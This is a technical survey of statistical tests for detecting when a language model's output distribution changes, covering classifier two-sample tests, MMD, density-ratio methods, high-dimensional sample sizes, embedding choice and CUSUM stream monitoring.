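If a classifier can distinguish new replies from old ones, the distribution has changed. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label each reply as old or new, shuffle the pooled data and split them into two parts. They train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the other. If nothing has changed, each prediction on the held-out part has a 50% chance of being correct, so the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution, which gives the p-value without permutations.

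The classifier also estimates the density ratio. Let c(x) be the probability that an observation x came from the current sample, and let n and n' be the sizes of the current and reference samples. Bayes' rule gives

c(x) = n p(x) / (n p(x) + n' p'(x)),

and rearranging this gives

p(x)/p'(x) = (n'/n) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

The density ratio is thus the classifier's odds multiplied by a known constant. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses this relationship to approximate the likelihood ratio test. The classifier's probability also gives the relative density ratio, because c(x) = α r_α(x) when α is the current sample's share of the pooled data, n/(n + n'). With samples of equal size, α = 0.5, so a refusal in the three-category example has c = 0.10/0.11 = 0.91, and doubling this gives a relative density ratio of 1.82.

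RuLSIF with this α is a classifier. Using least squares to fit αg(x) to labels of 1 for current observations and 0 for reference observations gives the same loss as RuLSIF, apart from constants. The methods differ mainly in how they use the fitted function, and reducing it to an accuracy discards information. In the three-category example, the best possible classifier is right only 55% of the time. With 100 held-out replies from each period, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a power of about 41%. A permutation test that counted only refusals in the same 200 replies would have a power of about 85%. The accuracy test has less power because it gives a refusal, with odds of 10 to 1, no more weight than a request for clarification, with odds of 1.11 to 1.

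Liu, Xu and colleagues show that the accuracy test is an MMD test whose kernel depends only on which side of the decision boundary each observation falls. They recommend instead comparing the classifier's average score in the two samples, or learning a full kernel, which worked even better.

Classifier tests can still work well on text. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used them to distinguish machine-learning papers on different topics, such as neuroscience and Bayesian inference. At a 1% significance level and with 138 to 394 test examples, a small neural network detected the difference every time for all five pairs of topics. The standard MMD test detected it 88% to 100% of the time. The topics have quite different vocabularies, though, so this task is much easier than telling apart two versions of one model.

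Zsolnai, Lörch and Arnold (2025), in *Neural Total Variation Distance Estimators for Changepoint Detection in News Data*, applied a simple linear classifier to embeddings of news articles. They used 1 minus twice its error rate as a lower bound on the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). On artificial articles that switched topic on a known day, the estimated change date was off by 0.9 days on average. On real articles from *The Guardian*, the method's main change point in a year was on average 39 days from the nearest listed historical event, compared with 111 days for a random date. They did not calculate a false-alarm rate.

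An operator can also use a classifier to see what has changed, by reading the replies it most confidently labels as new. But the difference it finds may be trivial. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared real photographs with computer-generated ones pixel by pixel, all their tests told the two apart almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generator left faint checkerboard patterns. To get a useful comparison, they had to use features from an image-recognition network instead. Similarly, a classifier could reach near-perfect accuracy just because a language model had started formatting lists differently, even if the content of its replies had stayed the same.

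### Testing one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples on a single measurement, such as the length of a reply. For every possible value, it finds the share of each sample at or below that value, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With 200 replies in each sample and a 5% false-alarm rate, the gap has to exceed about 0.136 for the test to report a difference.

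An operator can test every coordinate of an embedding in this way, but 1,000 tests at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each test has to reach 0.005%, which raises the required gap to 0.23. To detect the same gap as a single test, the operator needs almost three times as many replies. That is a fairly modest increase for 1,000 features, and the test also identifies which feature changed.

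The more serious problem is that one-feature tests can't detect a change in how features relate to each other. Suppose a model used to give long answers to hard questions and short answers to easy ones, and now does the reverse. If half the questions are hard, the distributions of length and difficulty haven't changed, so a test on either feature misses it. Small changes in many features can also each fall below the corrected threshold, even though a test that pooled them would detect a difference.

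The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also weak at detecting changes in rare outputs. A rise in refusals from 1% to 10% produces a gap of 0.09, the same as a rise from 46% to 55%, although the first is much stronger evidence of a change. With 200 replies in each sample, the test usually misses both. For yes-or-no features such as refusals, it is better to test the counts directly.

### Why the tests respond differently to rare outputs

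Most of these methods measure the same differences, p(x) − p'(x), but weight them differently. The table compares them on the three-category example, in which refusals rise from 1% to 10% and answers fall from 90% to 80%. For MMD, two replies have similarity 1 if they are the same kind and 0 otherwise. For energy distance, replies of different kinds are a distance of 1 apart.

| Measure | Formula, summed over the categories | Value | Share due to refusals |
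|---|---|---|---|
| Squared MMD or energy distance | (p − p')² | 0.018 | 45% |
| Total variation distance | ½ abs(p − p') | 0.10 | 45% |
| Relative Pearson, α = 0.5 | ⅛ (p − p')² / (0.5p + 0.5p') | 0.020 | 92% |
| Relative Pearson, α = 0.1 | 0.405 (p − p')² / (0.1p + 0.9p') | 0.18 | 97% |
| Plain Pearson | ½ (p − p')² / p' | 0.41 | 99% |

MMD gives refusals less weight than ordinary answers because the share of ordinary answers changed slightly more. The Pearson divergences divide each squared difference by a probability, so they give rare outputs far more weight. The extra weight helps if dangerous outputs are rare, but it also amplifies noise.

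*(De)-regularized Maximum Mean Discrepancy Gradient Flow* (Chen, Mustafi and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this relationship. Both MMD and the χ² divergence (twice the plain Pearson divergence) measure how far the density ratio is from 1, but MMD first smooths the ratio with the kernel, which flattens sharp peaks. The paper defines a measure between the two, DrMMD, with a parameter λ that controls the amount of smoothing. In the three-category example, DrMMD replaces the p' in the plain Pearson denominator with p' + λ. RuLSIF's α has a similar effect because it adds some of p to the denominator.

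### MMD against the density-ratio test

Yamada and colleagues compared their test with MMD on the ten classification datasets described earlier. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of false alarms when both samples came from one class. The second is the percentage of missed differences when half of one sample came from another class.

| Data | Features | Observations per sample | MMD | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.95 |
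|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2 | 100 | 2 / 80 | 7 / 10 | 8 / 2 | 8 / 17 |
| Thyroid | 5 | 19 | 2 / 72 | 5 / 81 | 5 / 65 | 12 / 80 |
| Titanic | 5 | 21 | 8 / 79 | 14 / 86 | 8 / 87 | 11 / 88 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 85 | 5 / 38 | 13 / 42 | 9 / 47 | 18 / 57 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 29 | 2 / 91 | 9 / 75 | 6 / 80 | 8 / 79 |
| Solar flares | 9 | 100 | 7 / 59 | 9 / 81 | 5 / 55 | 7 / 66 |
| Heart | 13 | 38 | 4 / 47 | 15 / 28 | 9 / 40 | 7 / 62 |
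| German credit | 20 | 100 | 7 / 59 | 9 / 55 | 8 / 44 | 11 / 68 |
| Ringnorm | 20 | 100 | 5 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 15 / 2 |
| Waveform | 21 | 66 | 7 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 7 / 2 | 12 / 0 |
| Average | | | 4.9 / 52.5 | 9.6 / 45.8 | 7.4 / 42.2 | 10.9 / 51.9 |

The density-ratio test with α = 0.5 missed fewer differences than MMD on six datasets and more on three. On the banana data, it missed 2% and MMD missed 80%. On the diabetes data, MMD had both fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

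Yamada and colleagues conclude that the density-ratio test with α = 0.5 tends to outperform MMD at detecting real differences, but the evidence is weak. The banana data account for three quarters of the gap between the two tests' averages. Without them, MMD misses 49% of differences and the density-ratio test misses 47%, and the density-ratio test still raises more false alarms. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to MMD, because Yamada and colleagues set its kernel width by maximizing the MMD itself, the rule that Liu, Xu and colleagues later found to be notably worse. With a better kernel width, MMD might have detected many more of the differences in the banana data.

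The extra false alarms probably arise because the test keeps the smaller of the p-values from the two directions of the divergence. Each direction alone has a 5% false-alarm rate, but the chance that at least one raises a false alarm can be as high as 10%. At α = 0.5 the two directions usually agree, so keeping the smaller p-value adds fewer false alarms.

The operator can fix this problem by combining the two directions into one score before shuffling and computing the same combined score after each shuffle. Ribero and colleagues suggest using the average or the maximum of the two divergences. Doubling the smaller p-value also works but is more conservative.

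### Newer comparisons

Ribero and colleagues compared MMD with permutation tests based on several density-ratio divergences. Their first benchmark added smooth bumps to a uniform distribution in one or two dimensions. MMD had the most power, and DrMMD was fairly close. The second benchmark added a very narrow peak to an exponential distribution, in a region where observations are otherwise rare, and at most about 5% of the observations came from the peak. DrMMD had more power than MMD, which did poorly when the peak was small. This fits the weights in the table above, but it is only indirect evidence about RuLSIF, because DrMMD smooths the plain density ratio instead of using the relative one.

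A test that estimates the density ratio can still perform poorly. Ribero and colleagues also tested KALE, a regularized version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio. On ten-dimensional data from image classifiers, MMD and DrMMD detected every difference between retrained or altered models, while KALE detected at most half in any comparison.

In a large set of simulations, Rolke (2026, *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data*) found that MMD was the best single choice for continuous data, but that any one method can fail badly on some kinds of change. For data with more than two dimensions, Rolke recommends using MMD alongside a test that counts how many of each observation's five nearest neighbors come from the same sample and one that compares average distances. *High-dimensional two-sample testing* (2026)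 includes a simulated example in which MMD and energy distance performed poorly but a nearest-neighbor test remained competitive.

One-feature tests cannot detect a change in the relationship between two features if each feature keeps its own distribution. In Rolke's simulations of such changes, a χ² test on a coarse grid often had much more power than any other method. This test is practical only in two dimensions, but an operator could apply it to a few important pairs of features, such as reply length and question difficulty.

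An operator who doesn't know what kind of change to expect can run several tests and correct for the number of tests. Ribero and colleagues' combined test, f-Agg, does this with MMD and the density-ratio divergences. On the smooth bumps, it had more power than any single test except MMD.

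## How much power do the tests keep in high dimensions?

Most of the datasets in the comparisons so far had between 1 and 21 features, while a text embedding often has 768 or 4,096. Extra dimensions cause two separate problems. A small change is hard to detect when hundreds of coordinates add noise. A large change can leave the two distributions with so little overlap that their density ratio is hard to estimate, even though the change itself is easy to detect.

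### A small change among many coordinates

Suppose that reply embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. A change in the model then moves their mean by a distance δ. The tester collects n replies from each period and computes the squared distance between the two sample means. If nothing has changed, each coordinate of the difference has variance 2/n. The squared distance over d coordinates then averages 2d/n, with a standard deviation of √(8d)/n. The shift adds δ² to the average, so the signal in units of noise is

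δ² ÷ (√(8d)/n) = nδ²/√(8d).

For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, this ratio must reach about 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49. With δ = 0.5, the tester needs about 780 replies per sample at d = 768 and 1,800 at d = 4,096. These figures come from treating the squared distance as normally distributed and ignoring the extra noise that the shift adds. A more exact calculation gives about 820 and 1,840.

A tester who knew the direction of the shift could project every embedding onto it and would need only about 50 replies per sample, whatever the number of dimensions. Most of the replies a test requires are therefore needed because the direction is unknown. The required sample grows with the square root of the dimension d and with 1/δ², where δ is the size of the shift, so halving the shift quadruples the sample, while moving from 768 to 4,096 dimensions multiplies it by about 2.3.

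The best test also depends on how many coordinates change. The table gives the replies needed per sample to detect the same shift, δ = 0.5, at d = 768. The second test uses only the coordinate with the largest difference and applies a Bonferroni correction.

| Test | Whole shift in one coordinate | Shift spread evenly over all 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between the means | 780 | 780 |
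| Largest difference in any one coordinate | 190 | 7,800 |
| Projection onto the known direction | 50 | 50 |

An operator rarely knows which column applies. Zhao and Feng (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions*, combine the p-values from both kinds of statistic, one that adds up evidence from all coordinates and one that takes the maximum. Their method compares ranks within each coordinate, so it can also detect changes in shape that leave the mean and covariance unchanged. But like other one-feature tests, it would miss a change that affected only the relationships between coordinates.

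### Why kernel and distance tests lose power

MMD and energy distance depend on distances between observations, and in high dimensions these distances are nearly the same. In the Gaussian example at d = 768, two replies from the same period are about 39.2 apart, give or take 1. A shift of 0.5 increases the average distance between an old reply and a new one by only 0.003. The tests can detect such a small difference only by averaging over very many pairs.

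Even so, researchers long believed that these tests worked well in high dimensions. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, trace the belief partly to the design of earlier simulations. In one well-known experiment, the mean shifted by 1 in every coordinate, and power fell very slowly as the number of dimensions grew. But each new coordinate also increased the total shift, which made the problem easier. In another experiment, the mean shifted by 1 in the first coordinate only, and power fell quickly.

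Reddi and colleagues propose a fair comparison that holds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence constant as the dimension grows. This divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the numerator distribution, and it governs how hard two distributions are to tell apart. For the Gaussian shift it equals δ²/2, so it stays constant if only one coordinate moves by a fixed amount but grows with the dimension if every coordinate does. With the divergence held constant, the power of MMD fell with dimension at every kernel width they tried. It also fell when the two distributions had the same mean and differed only in the variance of one coordinate.

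Another source of the belief was a theorem that the error in estimating MMD does not depend on the dimension. The theorem is correct, but the quantity being estimated shrinks. With a Gaussian kernel as wide as the typical distance between observations, Reddi and colleagues find that the squared MMD for a mean shift is approximately

δ² / (e(d + 2)), where e ≈ 2.718.

For δ = 0.5 and d = 768 this is 0.00012, about a thousandth of the KL divergence of 0.125. The noise in the estimate also shrinks, but only like 1/√d, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls like 1/√d, as in the formula for the squared distance between means.

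Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) explain this match in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*. They prove that for large samples in high dimensions, MMD with a Gaussian kernel and energy distance have the same power against a mean shift as tests designed only for means. The sample sizes of 780 and 1,800 are therefore a reasonable guide for MMD. They also prove that when all directions are equally noisy, no test can do better against shifts in every possible direction. A monitor can need fewer samples only if its design uses some knowledge of what the change will look like.

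The same work gives some guidance on choosing the kernel width. A common default, the median heuristic, sets the width to the median distance between observations. In the setting of the theorem, any larger width gives the same power against a mean shift. A width that is much too small is far worse, because the squared MMD then shrinks exponentially with dimension. But with heavier-tailed Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, Reddi and colleagues found that larger widths worked better than the median heuristic.

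The coordinates of real embeddings are correlated and differ in spread, so an operator may need more or fewer replies than in the Gaussian example. Measuring power on the operator's own data is more reliable than calculating it from the formula.

### Density-ratio estimates in more dimensions

These theorems don't cover RuLSIF, although its Gaussian kernel depends on the same distances. The most direct evidence on RuLSIF comes from Yamada and colleagues' outlier experiment. They took one sample of 100 regular observations and a second in which an average of 5% were outliers, then used the estimated ratio to rank the second sample. The outliers' center was 3 standard deviations from the regular observations' center in every dimension, so the comparison is fair in Reddi and colleagues' sense. The table gives the average AUC over 1,000 trials.

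| Dimensions | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.933 | 0.926 | 0.896 |
| 5 | 0.882 | 0.891 | 0.894 |
| 10 | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.859 |

Someone who knew both distributions could reach an AUC of 0.983 in any number of dimensions, so all of the decline comes from estimating the ratio. The decline is smallest for α = 0.95, where AUC falls by 0.037 between 1 and 10 dimensions, compared with 0.091 for α = 0. According to Yamada and colleagues, a small α preserves a sharp dip in the ratio where the outliers are, which helps when the method can estimate the ratio accurately. In more dimensions it can't, so a smoother target works better. This suggests trying larger values of α on embeddings, though 10 dimensions are far fewer than an embedding's 768.

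Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* that uLSIF and KLIEP recovered the pattern of the plain ratio in 2 dimensions but did much worse in 10. Both methods estimate the ratio with a weighted sum of functions. Approximating a ratio in d dimensions with error ε takes about (1/ε)^(d/s) functions, where s is the ratio's smoothness (roughly, how many derivatives it has). For ε = 0.1 and s = 2, that is 10 functions in 2 dimensions and 100,000 in 10. RuLSIF estimates a bounded ratio but uses the same kind of sum, so it has the same problem.

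Wang and colleagues instead write the density ratio as a product of functions that each depend on a single projection of the data, and fit them one after another. This works well if a few projections capture most of the difference between the two distributions. Neural networks are more flexible, but they need much more data.

### When the distributions barely overlap

Even a neural network with plenty of data can estimate the ratio badly if the two distributions are far apart. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density chasm and observe it when the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats. In the Gaussian example, 20 nats corresponds to an overall shift of 6.3 standard deviations, or only 0.23 standard deviations in each of 768 coordinates.

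A classifier shows the cause most clearly, because its odds give the density ratio. At 20 nats, the best classifier for the Gaussian example labels 99.9% of observations correctly. Once a classifier separates the samples almost perfectly, making it more confident barely changes its training loss, so it is hard to tell from the data whether a ratio is a million or a billion. We could tell from observations in the region between the two distributions, but there are almost none. Rhodes and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, one a million times narrower than the other. Even with 10,000 observations and only one unknown parameter, the fitted ratio was far from the true one. Collecting more data is a poor remedy, because the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

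This failure is mostly harmless for monitoring. A two-sample test only has to detect whether the ratio differs from 1, which is true of both a million and a billion. In a permutation test, each shuffled sample mixes old and new observations, so its estimated ratios stay much closer to 1 and the original score stands out.

The relative density ratio reduces the error further. At α = 0.5, a plain ratio of a million becomes 1.999998 and a billion becomes 2 to eight decimal places. However, this also limits the score, because the relative Pearson divergence can't exceed (1/α − 1)/2, which is 0.5 at α = 0.5 and 4.5 at α = 0.1. An operator who sees a score near this limit knows that the distributions have almost separated, but can't use it to judge which of two very large changes is larger.

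The accuracy of the ratio does matter when someone uses it as a weight, for example to estimate from old logs how a model would perform on a new mix of prompts. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) uses RuLSIF in this way to compare language models. It reduces embeddings of exam questions with principal components analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, then estimates the ratio between college-medicine and clinical-knowledge questions. The reweighted comparisons closely matched those made directly on the other subject. But the two subjects were fairly similar, and the paper does not use the ratio to test for a change.

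Weighting whole texts or conversations is harder. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the ratios at each step are independent and identically distributed, the average squared ratio for a sequence grows exponentially with its length. If that average is 1.01 for one token, it is about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. Longer replies can therefore contain more evidence of a change while making the full ratio much harder to estimate.

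Telescoping divides the gap into smaller steps. Rhodes and colleagues construct intermediate datasets between the two samples and write

p/p' = (p/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (p_m/p').

They fit a classifier to each neighboring pair and multiply the estimated ratios. For numerical data, each intermediate observation is a weighted combination of one observation from each end. For discrete data, they replace one block of coordinates at a time. In the Gaussian example, ten equal steps across a 20-nat gap each have a divergence of only 0.2 nats, because divergence grows with the square of the distance.

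*Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) points out that telescoping needs a separate model for each step and that too few steps leave part of the chasm in place. Rhodes and colleagues reduce the first problem by sharing most of the network between steps. Newer methods use a continuous path of distributions p_t from one distribution to the other. A network learns how quickly log p_t(x) changes with t, and integrating this rate along the path gives the logarithm of the ratio. Numerical integration is slow, so *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces it with a formula that takes a single step.

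Estimating density ratios remains hard in high dimensions even with intermediate distributions. Kimura and Bondell (2024), in *Density Ratio Estimation via Sampling along Generalized Geodesics on Statistical Manifolds*, tried several curved paths between Gaussian distributions. On one of the better paths, the average error in the ratio rose from 124 in 2 dimensions to 3,665 in 5. They also built a permutation test on their estimator. When the distributions differed, its p-values fell with larger samples, as expected, but they tested it only on one-dimensional data. An operator who only needs to detect a change has little reason to use intermediate distributions, since the changes they handle are already the easiest to detect.

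### Choosing features

Small changes are the main difficulty for a monitor, and running the test on a few well-chosen features makes them easier to detect. Suppose 32 of the 768 coordinates in the Gaussian example contain the whole shift. A test on those 32 needs about 160 replies per sample instead of 780. Reducing the dimension only helps if the remaining features keep enough of the shift. A random projection to 32 dimensions keeps on average only 1/24 of the squared shift, and the test then needs about 3,800 replies per sample. PCA can also lose much of the shift, because the directions in which replies vary most may not be those in which the model has changed.

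In *Failing Loudly*, an influential early study, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared features for detecting shifts. They used two collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), with 784 raw values per image, and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), with 3,072. They altered the test sets by adding noise to images, rotating and shifting them, removing examples of one class, or making small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They ran tests at the 5% level with 10 to 10,000 images from the altered sets and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

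The features included raw pixels, PCA components, random projections, the internal codes of autoencoders (networks with a narrow middle layer), and the class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier. The researchers tested each feature separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and a Bonferroni correction, or all of them together with MMD. They also trained a classifier to tell the two samples apart, as in the test described earlier. The table shows the share of shifts that some of the main combinations detected.

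| Features | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Image classifier's probabilities | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Learned during the test | Classifier accuracy | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Tests on the image classifier's output probabilities detected shifts best overall. Training had made the classifier insensitive to much of the variation in the pixels, and it has only ten outputs, so the correction for multiple tests is mild. The classifier trained to separate the samples did badly with 100 images because it had to learn its features from those images alone. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that testing features one at a time worked about as well as MMD.

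The power was still modest, and it depended more on the change than on the method. Using the image classifier's probabilities for 100 images, the tests detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. They detected 64% of shifts that affected all the images and 25% of those that affected a tenth of them. Rare attacks in traffic are similarly diluted, which makes them hard to detect. With enough data, the tests also detected a difference that nobody had introduced, between MNIST's official training and test sets, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

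These results are for image classifiers, and Rabanser and colleagues left language as an open question. Recent work on text suggests that general-purpose embeddings are good features for detecting many kinds of change. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) applied three versions of a kernel test to embeddings from a small Qwen3 model. On oncology notes, with 1,500 observations, power was about 83% and the false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5%. All three versions had almost the same power, so using a deep kernel added little once the text was in a good embedding.

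*ASK-NN* (2026) used a nearest-neighbor test on embeddings to compare human-written with machine-generated texts. Its large-sample formula for p-values could give the wrong false-alarm rate on real text. Computing p-values by shuffling the labels instead kept the rate close to the intended level, and power stayed high. Zhao and Feng also use such permutations because their large-sample formulas can be noticeably inaccurate for moderate samples.

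Another option is to reduce the embeddings to a single number before testing. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) computes the cosine similarity between pairs of outputs and compares the distributions of similarities, partly to avoid the problems of high dimensions. This simplifies the test, but two different changes can produce the same similarities.

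Testing a single number does not guarantee high power either. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token, for 80 combinations of model and dataset. The median gap between the two classes of output was only 0.10. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a gap of that size reaches the threshold only with about 370 independent observations in each sample. Across sample sizes from 50 to 10,000 tokens, 65% of tests detected a difference, and some combinations still lacked full power at 10,000. Tokens from the same reply are not independent, so the effective sample sizes were probably smaller than these counts.

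Better statistics can still help when good features are unavailable. *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025) reports almost perfect power on one simulated change in 1,500 dimensions, where the strongest competing test had a power of about 0.4. This is consistent with the limit that Ramdas and colleagues proved, because that limit concerns mean shifts. According to the paper, every test should lose power as dimensions are added to its simulations, though some should lose it more slowly than others.

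### Learning features from the data

Liu, Xu and colleagues designed their deep kernels for high-dimensional data. As with the classifier test, the operator has to train the kernel on one part of the data and test on the rest, because a kernel fitted to chance differences between the samples would raise false alarms.

Splitting the replies between learning and testing can increase the number needed. The tester in the Gaussian example could use some replies to estimate the direction of the shift and test the others along that direction. Using more replies for learning improves the estimate but leaves fewer for the test. With δ = 0.5 and d = 768, the best split needs about 1,150 replies per sample in total, compared with 780 for the simple test, which involves no learning. Learning helps only if the change has some structure that the network can find more easily than an arbitrary direction,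 such as a few distinctive phrases.

An operator can avoid most of this loss by learning the features from other data. They could quantize their model, edit its system prompt or fine-tune it slightly, and train the features to distinguish these altered versions from the original. This leaves all of the new replies for testing. If a real change resembles one of these alterations, the required sample could fall from 780 towards the 50 needed when the direction of the change is known. If it doesn't, the learned features may be worse than a general embedding, so it makes sense to test with both and correct for running two tests.

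### How an embedding can erase a change

No test can recover information that the features have discarded. Suppose an embedding averages the vectors of the words in a reply. Then "the drug is safe, not dangerous" and "the drug is dangerous, not safe" have the same embedding, because averaging ignores word order. If a model began giving the second answer wherever it used to give the first, the embeddings would not change, and any test on them would raise alarms only at its false-alarm rate, however many replies the operator collected.

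Modern embedding models take word order into account, but *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* warns that they can still map distinct texts to the same vector. An embedding model that reads only the first 512 tokens of a reply would miss any change after that point. An embedding that captures only part of a change also makes a larger sample necessary. If it moves only slightly when a recommended dose changes from 5 mg to 50 mg, so that the shift is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the required sample rises from 780 to about 78,000.

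Rabanser and colleagues considered such hidden shifts very unlikely unless an adversary designs them, and they did not offer their method as a defense against adversaries. The risk is greater for language models because developers train many embedding models to give similar vectors to texts on the same topic, and a harmful answer can closely resemble a safe one. Operators should measure the most important behaviors directly, for example by counting refusals, extracting doses or checking whether code runs, and test these measurements alongside the embeddings. To measure the monitor's power against the changes they care about, they can also replace a known share of stored replies with altered ones and see how often it raises an alarm.

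## How can a continuous stream be monitored without constant false alarms?

An operator who runs a two-sample test every hour at the 5% level makes 8,760 comparisons a year. Even if the model never changes, about 438 of them will be false alarms, and only 29% of days will have none.

A stricter significance level reduces false alarms. At 0.011%, an hourly test raises one a year on average. But each test uses only one hour of data, so a small change that lasts for weeks may never produce strong enough evidence in any single hour.

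*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied products in which a second language model, called a judge, continuously scores quality. A common way to check the judge is to compare its recent scores with human ones, rerunning a 5% significance test after every new score. This raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a change, 16 of the 60 reported detections came before the change happened.

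In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five common detectors once a day for 30 simulated days, using census records with 14 features rather than text. To count false alarms, Singh drew each day's batch from the reference data. To measure detection, Singh gradually shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, using batches of 200. The table gives averages over five runs. PSI (population stability index) compares histograms, and LSDD estimates the difference between two densities instead of their ratio.

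| Detector | Alarm rule | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Batches of 500 | Drift days detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | Index above 0.2 | 30 | 29 | 1.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Classifier | AUC of 0.6 or more | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 46% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 5% level | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD | 5% level | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 74% |
| MMD | 5% level | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% |

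PSI did so badly on small batches because its threshold doesn't change with sample size. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n for a batch of size n, or 0.18 for a batch of 50. At that batch size, at least one of the 14 features will nearly always exceed 0.2.

The low counts for the other tests are harder to trust. A test at the 5% level should average 1.5 false alarms over 30 days, but MMD averaged about 0.2. Singh also writes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. The study is better evidence against fixed thresholds like PSI's than for the safety of daily testing at the 5% level.

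### CUSUM

CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954, carries evidence over from one observation to the next. It keeps a running total

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln[p(x_t)/p'(x_t)]), with W_0 = 0,

and raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold b. In the three-category example, where refusals rise from 1% to 10%, each refusal adds 2.30 to the total, each request for clarification adds 0.11, and each answer subtracts 0.12. The total falls by 0.07 per reply on average before the change and rises by 0.15 after it. Resetting at zero stops a long normal period from building up a debt that later evidence would have to repay. As Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, explain, W_t is also the largest log-likelihood ratio over every possible time of change, so CUSUM searches all of them while storing a single number.

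Statisticians describe such a monitor by its average run length, which is the average time to the first false alarm if nothing changes, and its detection delay, which is the average time from a change to the alarm, because a false-alarm rate for one test no longer describes it well. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives a proof that CUSUM's average run length is at least e^b. The delay is approximately b divided by the KL divergence of p from p', which is the average evidence per observation after the change. According to a classic result that Wang and Xie review, no method can do much better when false alarms must be rare.

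Suppose an operator suspects that a provider will replace a model with a particular quantized version, and can run both. For each response, the operator adds up the log probabilities each model gives to the tokens, then subtracts the original model's total from the quantized model's. If this log-likelihood ratio averages 0.5 nats (units of natural logarithm) after the switch, a threshold of ln(1000), about 6.9, gives a delay of about 6.9/0.5, or 14 responses. The average run length before a false alarm is at least 1,000 responses, and about 6,400 if the log ratios follow a bell curve.

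The detection delay grows slowly as false alarms become rarer, because the threshold is the logarithm of the guaranteed average number of responses between false alarms. Raising that average from a thousand to a million only doubles the delay, to 28 responses.

CUSUM helps most with small changes. If the evidence averages only 0.01 nats per response and the operator accepts one false alarm per million responses, CUSUM would take about 820 responses to detect the change. Testing separate batches of 100 would take about 9,500. Batches of 1,000 would take about 1,100 but would be slow to report a large change.

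### When the new distribution is unknown

These delays assume that p is known. If the model changes to some other distribution q, the average evidence per observation is KL(q‖p') − KL(q‖p). This is negative whenever q is closer to the reference distribution p' than to p, so the running total keeps returning to zero. For example, a monitor built to detect an increase in refusals would miss a model that stopped refusing.

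An operator who can list the suspected alterations can run one CUSUM for each. With 100 alterations, raising every threshold by ln(100), or 4.6, preserves the false-alarm guarantee and adds about nine responses to the delay in the quantization example. Without a list, the monitor has to learn the new distribution from the stream. *Sequential Change Point Detection via Denoising Score Matching* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this with the most recent w observations, using gradients of the log density instead of density ratios. Its bound on the delay has extra terms that grow with w but matter less as the threshold rises.

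Adiga and Tandon (2022), in *Unsupervised Change Detection using DRE-CUSUM*, split a record at an arbitrary point, estimate the density ratio between the two parts, and sum its logarithm along the record. On average, the sum rises until the true change and falls after it, wherever the split is. For live data, they repeat this on a sliding window of recent observations.

The results were good on data much simpler than text. On a 50-dimensional artificial series with repeated changes in the mean, a neural network trained with the KLIEP loss made no errors, while one trained by least squares missed 14% of the changes. On accelerometer recordings with 35 changes of activity, a kernel version also missed 14%, compared with 37% to 74% for three standard methods. The kernel version raised about seven false alarms over 93,635 time steps, a rate of 0.0075%.

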